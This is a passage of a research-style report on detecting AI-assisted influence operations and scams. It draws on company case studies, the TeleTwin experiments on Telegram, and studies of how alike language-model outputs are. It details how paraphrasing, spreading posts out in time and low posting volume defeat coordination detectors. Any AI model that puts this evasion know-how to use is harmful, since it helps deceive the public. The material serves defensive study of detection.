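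The operators had reason to exaggerate in reports to their superiors and took credit for some events they had not caused, so OpenAI compared their claims with public evidence. In one report, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a wartime nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), a Peruvian outlet reported that one such event had taken place, and a Polish report on it prompted a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

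OpenAI rated this Russian operation Category Five on the Breakout Scale, the highest rating for any operation it had disrupted. The scale measures how far an influence operation spreads, from Category One, which stays on one platform with no outside audience, to Category Six, which has effects such as a change in policy. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the Russians were using AI as a shortcut and that "in this case it helped get them caught".

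The Iranians used ChatGPT more for content. They invented seven journalists, polished long articles on the US-Iran war and pitched the articles to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names, published between July 2025 and October 2026 by about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI thought the activity looked like the work of a commercial contractor but could not identify who was behind it.

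In an earlier case, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), ordinary promotional posts led investigators to the wider operation. The AI-generated posts promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described expert community in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, including articles from Cambridge University Press and the Migration Policy Institute.

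Matching the text would have proved plagiarism, but it would have led back to real scholars. The evidence of Russian involvement came from the ChatGPT accounts, whose users wrote prompts in Russian and told the model to hide signs of their native language. Another clue was an article on the website that called Germany's "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for a traffic light. Outsiders could also check the institute's claims about its experts. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that none of the council's current and former experts listed by the institute had heard of it.

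### Tips, and what repetition adds to them

An AI company may need outside help to recognise abuse. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. The network's members used ChatGPT to invent personas, translate messages to victims, and forge passports, legal notices and purchase confirmations.

This network ran scams involving fake investments, romances, gambling sites and police fines, sometimes mixing two in one conversation. A search for one script would have made it look like several networks. The scams followed the same order of persuasion, which OpenAI calls the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring emotion) and the sting (taking money). Most scammers follow that order, so it can't identify a particular network.

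The network's office work provided better evidence. Users translated staff messages, drafted internal announcements and recorded workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, so some of the users may have been trafficking victims. The scammers' own messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of targets and that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify these figures.

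Anthropic began investigating a campaign in Kenya after OpenAI told it that someone OpenAI had dealt with before was active again. Anthropic found a user who asked Claude for exactly 50 tweets at a time and wanted them to look like spontaneous public opinion. Some tweets praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise, and others claimed that the opposition was falling apart. The user reused the same template, word for word, to advertise retail brands, with a link in every fifth post. This repetition showed that one operator was selling both political and retail promotion, which fits the Kenyan trade in which agencies pay local influencers. Anthropic put the campaign in Category One.

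Several of Meta's cases followed the same course, from an initial lead to a large network. Email addresses from a US centre that coordinates work on fraud against older people led Meta to more than 2,000 accounts running investment scams. A few advertising accounts reported by a partner led to a network of more than 10,000 accounts and other assets promoting fake government benefits. In Taiwan, where fraudsters imitated convenience stores' parcel services, Meta compared newly registered domains with the patterns in earlier fake ones and found matching domains before the fraudsters had used them on its platforms. It blocked more than 10,000 domains and traced domains through posts to thousands of linked accounts.

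Template reuse clearly supplied an early clue in one of the six main cases, the news sites, and may have done so for the OrdinAIry People. It did not expose American Patriot, and investigators of the Cambodian network started from a tip. The known evidence in the two October cases came mostly from what the operators typed into ChatGPT. These cases better support using repetition in the second stage of an investigation, when a defender has one account, domain or email address and wants to find others linked to it.

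### What the published cases leave out

Six cases can't show how often each signal works, because nobody publishes the campaigns that defenders missed. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Trend Micro could describe American Patriot in detail only because the operator left his files exposed.

Published cases could overstate the share of operators who are careless. Suppose half of 100 campaigns are careless, and defenders catch 40% of those but only 4% of the careful ones. They will publish 20 careless cases and two careful ones, so a reader would conclude that 91% of operators are careless when the true figure is 50%.

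The record also depends on what each company can see. An AI company reports evidence from prompts because that is what it has, so operators who run their own models are mostly missing from its reports. However, it may see an operation earlier. WDBO quotes Anthropic's claim about influence operations that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built".

The selection effect can also make template reuse look less useful than it is. Platforms routinely remove repetitive networks, and analysts have little to write about a network that software removes in its first week. Hardly any of the campaigns that Facebook's SynchroTrap caught became named cases. Companies also withhold details of their methods. Anthropic has repeatedly said that it built detection around an operation's "behavioral signature" without describing the signature, presumably because operators would read the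 description.

The campaigns are changing in response. Meta reports that the people behind Doppelganger, a long-running Russian operation that imitates news outlets, have moved from one high-volume campaign to a series of smaller ones with different tactics. Because small groups are harder to detect, the large campaigns of the past may not show what defenders are missing now.

### More volume or more skill?

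Sadek and Fulde-Hardy reviewed nine influence operations and concluded that AI had increased their speed and scale but not their quality. The material contained poor grammar, watermarked profile pictures and video presenters whose lips did not match their words. CopyCop set up more than 200 websites in 2025. Shadow Play, a group of at least 30 pro-China YouTube channels, drew 120 million views, yet some videos had no comments and others had comments that were probably fake. In January 2023, researchers from Georgetown University, OpenAI and the Stanford Internet Observatory had predicted that campaigns would become more persuasive and harder to discover.

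The review covered well-documented operations, which are the most likely to have made visible mistakes. It appeared in November 2025, and some of its examples date from 2023, when AI tools were much weaker. The review generally found low reach, but the French government agency that tracks foreign interference judged that CopyCop had already achieved very high visibility.

Cases from 2026 give stronger evidence of skill. Linvill told NPR that AI had made the Iranians' articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them, which he thought a similar operation would have struggled to achieve a few years earlier. One outlet, the Middle East Monitor, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Its editors could have compared the four authors' articles, but a similar style might have shown only that they were all written with the same popular model.

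Another group, which Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition movement MEK, had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then talk to his contacts in his style. To Anthropic's knowledge, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account. A conversation like that contains no mass-produced text for outsiders to compare.

A platform aimed at Malaysian voters tried to disguise its accounts' fingerprints. It managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, gave each a warm-up period before use and regularly renewed their cookies and IP addresses. Despite these measures, Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread to authentic communities.

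Campaigns that used AI more skilfully have not reliably reached more people. Dark Clark had the widest reach, and it relied mainly on a fake email, unwitting employees and a historical grievance. OpenAI said that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". It also found that placing stories in established media reached more people than fake social media accounts did. This is a problem for defenders who rely on repetition, because a hundred articles under seven names give them far less to compare than thousands of comments.

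Fraud leaves investigators more evidence than influence campaigns do. Meta found scammers using AI at every stage, but not automating the whole process. They still had difficulty setting up convincing financial entities, moving money without losing victims' trust and laundering the proceeds. Those steps leave payment records whether or not AI wrote the messages.

The six main campaigns compare as follows.

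| Campaign | What AI generated | What the operator reused | First known clue | Confirmation | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrdinAIry People | Comments and replies in several languages | Prompts, grievances, profile pictures | Leaked prompts or mass off-topic comments; order unclear | Synchronised profile changes, similar phrasing | Over 500 accounts; users objected and administrators banned some |
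| 70 fake news sites | Rewritten news articles | Source stories, publishing times, hosting set-up | Near-identical articles within three minutes | Shared deployment identifier, account creation dates | Congo outlet the most popular; many followers fake |
| American Patriot | Images, posts, code, a chatbot | Persona prompt, posting schedule, stolen keys | Exposed infrastructure | Prompts, scripts and session records | About 17,000 subscribers; at least one victim's wallets emptied |
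| Dark Clark | Mainly internal reports; some fake documents and audio scripts | Invented persona and think tank | Use of ChatGPT, including reports to a superior | News coverage in Peru and Poland | Category Five; a response from a European politician |
| Bogus Bylines | Articles, pitches, comments, internal reports | Seven invented journalists | Use of ChatGPT | Nearly 100 published articles under those names | About a dozen outlets; comments drew little attention |
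| Cambodian scam network | Personas, translated messages, forged documents | Order of persuasion, types of persona | Lead from WhatsApp | Scam conversations and staff records in ChatGPT | Possibly hundreds of targets; losses unverified |

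## Testing whether rewriting by language models removes the signals

Published cases leave out the campaigns that escaped detection, so researchers also run experiments. They write a campaign, insert it into real data and count how many of its accounts each detector finds. They then change one thing about the campaign, such as its wording, and count again.

### Inserting campaigns of known membership

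Fraud researchers used this method years before language models could write a convincing post. In *FRAUDAR*, Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016) studied sellers of fake followers and reviews. They inserted groups of fake accounts into real networks linking users to what they follow or review. Some of the fake accounts also followed popular, honest targets to look normal, a tactic they called camouflage.

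In their survey of machine-written phishing, Chen and colleagues rewrote the same 1,600 messages in three ways. One method let a model rewrite freely as long as it kept names and other details consistent, another mainly swapped synonyms, and the third followed preset rules. Detectors' results differed significantly between the three sets, and because the original messages were the same, only the rewriting could explain the difference. But the detectors judged each message alone, so the experiment doesn't show whether rewriting also hides the similarities that link a group of messages.

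Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested groups in *TeleTwin*, published in October 2026. They collected 1.07 million messages that 195 public Telegram channels posted between March and August 2025. A Telegram channel broadcasts to its subscribers, and other channels can forward its posts. About a fifth of the messages concerned the conflicts in Gaza and Iran.

The researchers then invented campaigns of five, ten or twenty channels. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B, wrote each channel's posts in the voice of a real channel. Each day it wrote ten ordinary posts about the day's headlines, as cover, and either one or four posts that pushed the campaign's claim. All the claims were fictional. Some named invented organisations, such as a relief group that supposedly diverted aid convoys, and others were vague rumours, for example that a new humanitarian corridor would open.

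The 20 configurations varied in the following ways:

- **Wording:** every channel posted the same text, its own paraphrase, a paraphrase in either Russian or English, or a version in the voice of the channel it imitated (a "persona").
- **Timing:** the channels posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours.
- **Size and links:** the campaign had five, ten or twenty channels, with or without a shared link.
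- **Surroundings:** the campaign ran during a calm fortnight in July 2025 or the first two weeks of the Iran–Israel war in June.
- **Intensity:** each channel posted the claim four times a day or once.

The researchers generated each configuration three times, with new text and different channels to imitate, and averaged the results. They ran five detectors on each. The two simplest looked for identical texts or identical links within an hour. A synchrony detector looked for channels that posted in the same two-minute intervals more often than their activity would predict. The other two compared posts up to six hours apart, one by weighted word overlap and the other by semantic similarity, using embeddings that place Russian and English texts in the same space.

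### What rewording, delay and translation did

The table gives the AUC of each detector for 12 of the 20 configurations. Unless a row lists a different setting, campaigns had ten channels, no shared link, a claim with distinctive names, and four campaign posts per channel per day.

| Campaign | Identical text | Shared link | Synchrony | Word overlap | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
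| Copied, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copied, spread out | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Russian and English, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Personas, spread out | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
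| Paraphrased, spread out, shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, vague claim | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrased, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Personas, spread out, vague claim, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

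Identical-text matching found every copied campaign, but its score fell to between 0.36 and 0.53 once the model reworded the posts. The score for synchrony detection fell from 0.95–0.97 to 0.42–0.54 once the posts were hours apart. Link matching worked only when the channels shared a link. An operator can avoid all three detectors with a paraphrasing prompt and a scheduler. Some scores are below 0.5, probably because real news channels sometimes publish the same text and the reworded campaign almost never did, so the detector ranked the campaign below average.

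Word overlap was harder to defeat. In the calm fortnight, it kept an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 against reworded ten-channel campaigns that shared no link and whose claims had distinctive names. A paraphrase still includes the name of the invented relief group, and rare words carry the most weight. During the war, when organic channels posted more, the AUC was 0.81 for paraphrases and 0.84 for personas. Even in the calm fortnight, it fell to 0.74 for paraphrases of vague claims and 0.80 for vague claims spread in two languages. For personas spreading vague claims four times a day, the AUC was still surprisingly high, at 0.92. Between 3% and 6% of posts in the persona campaigns were exact copies, because the researchers used the original text when rewriting failed, and this may have helped the detector.

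Semantic similarity identified every campaign that posted its claim four times a day, with an AUC of 1.00 regardless of wording, timing or campaign size, and whether or not the messages were translated. In the ten-channel campaigns, at least 87% of the ten most suspicious channels belonged to the campaign.

The cover posts might have made this test too easy, since one model wrote them all from the same headlines. But the detector did much worse on campaigns that posted once a day, which used the same kind of cover, so most of the signal must have come from the campaign posts.

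### The quiet campaign

Posting less often helps the operator because of how the detector scores channels. For each pair of channels, it counts the matching posts and divides by √(*n*₁*n*₂), where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the channels' numbers of original posts. A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. Dividing by volume is necessary because large news channels covering the same events publish many similar posts.

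Suppose every campaign post matches its counterpart on each of the other campaign channels, and nothing else matches. A channel with four campaign posts and ten ordinary ones a day has links of 4/14, or 0.29, and a score of about 1.43. With one campaign post and ten ordinary ones a day, the links are 1/11, or 0.09, and the score is about 0.45. Among the real channels the researchers checked over one week, the median score was 0.14, and one channel in ten scored above 0.44. The campaign with four posts a day therefore scores far above almost every organic channel, but the one with a single post a day scores just inside the top tenth of them. Watching for longer would not raise the second campaign's score, because matches and posts would increase in proportion.

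The measured results fit this rough calculation. With 195 organic channels, the paraphrased campaign's AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 organic channels ranked above a campaign channel on average. For the personas, with an AUC of 0.87, about 25 did. Across three versions of each campaign, the lists of the ten most suspicious channels had 30 places in total. Paraphrased campaign channels took three of them (a precision of 0.10), and persona channels took one (0.03).

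If a defender lowered the threshold enough to catch eight of the ten persona channels, the detector would also flag 16.6% of the organic channels (about 32 of 195), and precision would be 20% (8/40). Campaign channels made up about 5% of the total in this experiment, a high share that favors the detector. If the same ten channels were mixed in with 1,950 organic ones and the error rate stayed the same, the detector would flag about 324 organic channels and precision would be 2.4%.

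Error rates varied widely by political perspective. At that threshold, the semantic detector wrongly flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of those that collect and repost open-source reports, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. Word overlap produced a different pattern during the war, when it flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels (about five of only eight) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones.

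Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain that the detectors wrongly flag channels as campaign members when those channels resemble one another, such as when several repost the same news agencies or when state-aligned outlets repeat one another's stories. Some of these flags may have been correct, because the researchers counted every real channel as organic, including official and state-media channels from Russia and Iran, and could not know whether any of them were working together. The researchers also assigned the political labels themselves and acknowledge that some may be contestable.

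### When a model writes the background

In a further experiment, Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulated Telegram in which organic channels could react to the campaign. The same Qwen model played 100 real channels, each based on its posts from March to May, while 20 state-affiliated channels replayed their real messages. The campaign channels joined as extra participants. In some runs their posts never reached the organic channels, and in others five organic channels followed each campaign channel.

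The researchers expected this test to be harder, and every detector failed. The semantic detector had an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61 across the six runs. At a threshold that caught 80% of the campaign channels, it also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 organic channels.

Part of the reason was dilution, because campaign channels in the simulation published about 45 ordinary posts a day, compared with ten before. Four campaign posts among nearly 50 add about 0.40 to a channel's score, which would be close to the top tenth of real channels, so dilution alone would have made a loud campaign look much like a quiet one.

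The larger reason was that the background was about 40 times higher in the simulation. The median organic score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for the same channels in reality, so an extra 0.40 made little difference. (A post can match several posts on another channel, so scores can exceed five.) All the simulated channels were reacting to the same headlines in the style of the same model, and they produced many posts with nearly the same meaning.

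The simulation reproduced some features of the real network well. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume, although the model's instructions did not mention the war. But a simple classifier could distinguish its posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96, and 52% of its posts concerned the conflict, compared with 27% of real ones. The 40-fold figure comes from 100 channels written by one model. Real users who adopt AI will use different models and prompts, and many users will still write their own posts, so the effect on a real platform should be smaller.

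Moltbook, a social network whose users are AI agents, provides some evidence from a less artificial setting. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares 3.25 million Moltbook posts from late January to the end of July 2026 with 1.08 million Reddit posts from 2008, when Reddit was similarly new. Agents' human owners choose their models and instructions, so Moltbook is probably more varied than the simulated Telegram. Posts within a Moltbook community were still more alike than posts within a Reddit community, and Moltbook's communities differed less from one another. The samples are 18 years apart and the platforms differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of AI authorship.

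When organic channels in the simulation could see the campaign, some repeated its claim in their own words, which Antonakaki and Ioannidis call narrative laundering. In each of the two runs with a paraphrased campaign, 15 channels did this, publishing 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. None did when the campaign was hidden from them. The semantic detector wrongly flagged 64 to 66 organic channels in each paraphrased run, and 11 of them had repeated the claim. Channels that a campaign has persuaded therefore look like members of it. How often this would happen in reality is unclear, because the simulated channels had no memory beyond their example posts and the last six hours of news, and real channel owners may be harder to persuade.

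### How alike language models are

A campaign's texts tend to stand out less if the model also gives similar answers to unrelated users. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases, and the similarity between answers from different models averaged 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen gave the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

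Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this is too low a bar, since any two answers to the same request share a subject and a format. They found that pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared subject and format don't explain all of the similarity. For example, when 15 models wrote metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river.

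The objection also matters to defenders. An embedding may put two people's comments on the same news story close together because they share a subject, even if the two people disagree about it.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) measured how alike human answers are, which neither of the previous two papers did. It used 390 requests in 13 languages, each answered by at least three people. Two people's answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.657, compared with 0.750 for answers from two different models and 0.857 for two answers from the same model. A check that compared short runs of characters, without embeddings, also gave a higher similarity for answers from the same model (0.275) than for people's answers (0.133).

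The gap in similarity between one model and a group of people ranged from 0.076 in Basque to 0.270 in Russian, though only Basque's ranking as the smallest held under every measure. Basque was also the only language in which different models were less alike than different people. The gap was wider where a model handled the language better, so model outputs in smaller languages may become more alike as models improve.

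An operator can try to counteract this sameness by changing the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably made answers more varied. However, *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (D K and Hatzel, 2026) found that stories by ten models were consistently more alike than human ones, and that telling the models what to avoid or changing the randomness of their word choice did not meaningfully help. The results may differ because Schaeffer and colleagues measured the spread of embeddings, whereas D K and Hatzel compared plots, and a model may vary its phrasing and imagery more readily than its story. An operator faces a similar limit because the campaign's claim has to stay the same.

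Similarities between model-written texts can expose a campaign when most other people write their own comments, but can hide it when most of them use models too. Suppose 1,000 accounts comment on a news story, and one operator uses a model to write the comments for 20 of them. Assume that those 20 comments all match one another, that two strangers who each ask a model for a comment get matching texts 30% of the time, and that comments people write themselves never match. The average number of matches per account would be as follows.

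| Organic accounts that use AI | Campaign account | Organic account that uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | – |
| 10% | 48 | 35 |
| 50% | 166 | 153 |

When no organic accounts use AI, the campaign is obvious. When 10% use it, a campaign account still has over a third more matches than an honest AI user, but at 50% the difference is under a tenth. The defender would then need something else that the 20 accounts share and the other AI users don't.

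### Two forecasts

Researchers disagree about how much of the signal will last. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, forecast groups of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories and pursue one goal while varying their tone and content. They expect fitting slang and irregular posting rhythms to help such groups evade detectors that look for synchrony. TeleTwin's results support this for copied text, shared links and timing. Schroeder and colleagues still want platforms to search continuously for improbable coordination. Because they don't think detection can be foolproof, they aim to make attacks more expensive and easier to discover.

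The more hopeful forecast is that some signals will survive because operators still have goals to meet and limited budgets. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, predict that detection based on content will fail, but recommend looking at response times, unusual network structure and sudden shifts in a population's opinions. Hooi and colleagues similarly argued in 2016 that a seller of fake followers can change the accounts' text at will but has to make the accounts follow paying customers.

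In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2025) simulated a platform with 40 organic agents and ten campaign agents told to promote a political candidate and a hashtag. When the campaign agents shared only this goal and did not know of one another, their posts had an average similarity of 0.89, against 0.62 for organic agents. Their reposts also overlapped more, with a similarity of 0.28 against 0.11. The similarity of their posts rose only to 0.90 when they were told who their allies were, and to 0.91 when they could also agree on a strategy every five rounds.

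So the goal alone produced nearly all the resemblance. The test favoured detection, though, because nobody had asked the campaign agents to hide and they all had much the same instructions. Half the organic agents opposed the candidate, so a comparison with independent supporters would probably have shown a smaller gap.

The budget argument depends on how much hiding costs the seller. Hooi and colleagues measure how dense a group of fake accounts and customers is. The simplest version divides the number of links between fake accounts and customers by the total number of accounts and customers. If 100 fake accounts each follow the same ten customers, the density is 1,000/110, or about 9.1. Following film stars as camouflage doesn't help the seller, because those links fall outside the group and leave its density unchanged. Their algorithm repeatedly removes the least connected account or customer,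 and keeps the densest group it finds along the way. They proved that this group is at least half as dense as the densest one that exists.

The seller can still hide by spreading the work over more accounts. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) points out that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to fraudsters who do this. If 1,000 accounts each follow one customer, the seller delivers the same 1,000 follows with a density of about 1. Verifying an account on X costs roughly $0.10, so the cost per follow rises from one cent to ten. The seller can't recover that cost by reusing the accounts for other customers, because that would raise the density again. The tenfold increase in this example would matter to a seller on thin margins but might not matter to a government.

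A campaign that reduces its activity to avoid detection may also have less influence. He and colleagues simulated 200 people discussing abortion and added AI agents who argued against the majority. Five or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and the majority began to weaken only with 40. With 80 agents, posting every eighth round instead of every round removed most of the effect. But in a smaller simulation, one agent whose posts reached all 50 people raised opposition from 10.4% to 42.9%. A quiet campaign could therefore succeed if a platform's recommendations spread its posts widely. Language models also played the people, so the results may not hold for real audiences.

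Many real operators have not yet tried to hide. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) found campaigns that still relied on copied text and concentrated retweeting. However, its search was for identical text, shared links and synchronised activity, so it would be expected to find such campaigns and miss any that varied all three.

The TeleTwin experiments also left out several things real operators do. The inserted channels had only two weeks of history, whereas an operator can buy or build up old accounts. Years of genuine posts would make an account look more credible and would further dilute the campaign posts for a defender who counted them. The experiments had no human operators, who might vary the argument itself instead of paraphrasing one text, and none of the campaigns changed tactics after detection. The detectors were limited too, because they used only public posts. They had no access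 to devices, sign-up records or payments, which rewording leaves unchanged, and they did not test whether the model's writing style revealed the channels.

TeleTwin lets a defender estimate only one drawback of using quiet channels, their lower posting volume. Ten channels that post a claim four times a day publish it 40 times, and the semantic detector finds all ten. An operator would need 40 quiet channels to publish the claim as often. If each were as hard to detect as the quiet personas, the threshold that catches 80% would flag 32 campaign channels and the same 32 organic ones, and precision would rise from 20% to 50%. With ten cover posts per channel, the operator would also need 440 posts a day instead of 140, which costs very little with a language model. Finding readers would be harder, because the operator would have to build 40 audiences instead of ten. A Telegram post reaches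 only a channel's own subscribers unless another channel forwards it.

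## Deciding whether a cluster is a campaign, and what to do

In Antonakaki and Ioannidis's Telegram experiment, the threshold that caught eight of ten quiet campaign channels also flagged about 32 real ones. Before acting on a cluster, a defender therefore has to find out whether one operator is behind it and whether that operator is deceiving anyone. A sensible order of checks is:

1. List the innocent causes that could explain the resemblance, and rule out as many as possible.
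2. Look for a second kind of evidence that does not come automatically with the first.
3. Compare the group with ordinary accounts in the same situation.
4. Have a person examine a sample.
5. Write down the conclusion and how confident it is.

Checking for innocent causes comes first because the results affect the later checks. If a shared AI tool might explain the resemblance, the second kind of evidence has to be something the tool could not have supplied, and the best comparison is with other users of that tool.

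### Innocent explanations

Defenders can see what accounts do but usually have to infer why, as Mannocci and colleagues point out. Sports fans, for example, may all promote their team at once without agreeing to. Suppose 300 accounts post one slogan within ten minutes of a band's tour announcement. Real fans would produce the same wording and timing, so neither is much evidence of a campaign. But real fans' accounts should differ in age, device and the other subjects they post about, and an operator would have to spend money to imitate that variety.

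A cluster may still call for action even if the people behind it are real. In 2021 Facebook added a category called coordinated social harm, for networks of mainly authentic users who organise to break its rules and hurt others.

News outlets that subscribe to the same agency publish the same text within minutes. A defender can find the agency's original, delete it from every article and compare what is left, such as headlines, added paragraphs and site code. If no agency published the text, a shared subscription does not explain the match. It also would not explain other links, such as the deployment identifier that connected the 70 fake news sites in Anthropic's case.

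Franchise sellers are harder to judge because one innocent cause can explain several matches. Forty cleaning businesses may use the same page design, price list and text, and take payments through one head office. The pages do have a common source, but nobody is hiding it. Each page should name the brand, and the head office can confirm its branches. The job scammers fail that check because they used one script for several competing companies.

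People who use the same AI writing tool may also produce similar texts. Objector, a British service, scans planning applications for grounds to object and writes letters and speeches for residents. If a dozen neighbours used it against one application, their letters would probably raise the same points. To check for this, a defender could generate several letters with the tool for that application. If the suspect letters are no more alike than those, the tool is enough to explain the similarity.

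### Public comments and the consent test

The common source of petitions and form letters is usually openly known. A campaign group writes a letter and its supporters send it, which is a normal part of politics. The test is whether the people named on the letters agreed to send them.

In June 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles, voted 7–5 against rules that would have favoured electric heaters over gas ones. Its agenda items typically attract a handful of comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 opposing emails. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a self-described AI-powered advocacy platform. Matt Klink, the public affairs consultant who hired CiviClick, is also a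 partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the owner of the local gas utility. He did not say who paid for the campaign.

CiviClick's tools can write custom letters instead of one form letter, so text matching can't show whether the named senders consented. Varied letters could come from 20,000 willing people who used the tool or from one client with a list of names. The number of emails is not conclusive either. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had approached more than half a million people, and a response from about 4% of them would produce 20,000 messages.

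Some of the emails looked odd. Several came from one CiviClick address under different names, although a platform might send all its users' letters from one address. Another email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that staff contacted 172 of the named senders. Five replied, of whom two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them.

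Unless those three had forgotten, some letters went out without consent, but it's unclear from the replies how many. Even if the five were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unauthorised letters would be about 15% to 95%. They probably weren't, because someone angry about a forged letter has more reason to reply. Estimating the share to within ten percentage points would take about 96 replies, which would mean contacting about 3,300 people at the same response rate. The agency called its check inconclusive and began considering a more aggressive one, along with a secure comment portal. CiviClick denies sending emails without consent, and Clevinger denies that the company used AI in this campaign.

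Similar complaints have come from elsewhere. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign targeting clean* (2026), a statement from a party to the dispute, describes emails sent to San Francisco Bay Area air regulators through another platform, Speak4. The San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten of the emails used people's names without their consent. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the supposed senders had not written them.

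To confirm comments, an agency could contact a random sample of commenters by post or telephone. This is slower than emailing every commenter a confirmation link but harder to fake, because an operator who invents the email addresses can click the links too.

A California law signed by the governor on 30 September 2026 makes consent central. It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to falsely represent that a real person contacted a government agency (text in GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). People may still use AI for their own comments if they send no more than an ordinary person reasonably would. Two civil liberties groups opposed an earlier version, arguing that it created barriers to participation without meaningfully addressing fraud (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1159 (Cabaldon)*, 2026).

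The final law only partly resolves that objection. Its ban covers only false claims made with AI, so an agency would need other laws to pursue a company that forged letters from an ordinary template. The law also lets agencies use the detection tools that large AI companies must provide under an earlier act. As the committee describes them, those tools cover audio, images and video, but most public comments are text. Even a perfect detector of AI text could not show whether the person named on a comment had agreed to it.

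Agencies can also make forgery less rewarding. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes software that groups comments by the issues they raise, with agencies disclosing how much weight they give to duplicates. Twenty thousand emails with the same argument would then count mainly as one argument that officials must answer. This works less well when board members judge public opinion by the number of emails. Genuine commenters also lose out in that case. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaign adviser, told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments people submit, the less credible all comments will become.

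### When a second match counts

With most clusters, the defender can't ask the senders and has to combine indirect evidence. One method starts with the odds that two items share an operator before the defender compares them (the prior odds), and multiplies these by a likelihood ratio for each match. The ratio is how often two items from one operator would match in that way, divided by how often two items from different operators would.

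Suppose the prior odds that the items have a common operator are 1 to 1,000. The items share a script, which favours a common operator 50 to 1, so the odds rise to 50 to 1,000, or 1 to 20. They also share a payment route, which favours a common operator 200 to 1. The odds are now 200 to 20, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the payment match is still worth 200 to 1 among items that already share the script. Phishing kits can have many buyers, and a seller might supply the payment route along with the script. All the buyers would then match on both, so the second match would add almost nothing and the odds would stay near 1 to 20.

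Even a few such buyers greatly weaken the evidence. Suppose one operator's items always share a payment route, and strangers' items normally do so one time in 200. If a tenth of the strangers with matching scripts got them from the same kit, about 10.5% of those strangers would share a payment route (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.005), so the likelihood ratio would fall from 200 to about 10.

| Strangers with the same script who got it from a kit that includes the payment route | Likelihood ratio of the payment match | Final odds | Probability of a common operator |
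|---|---|---|---|
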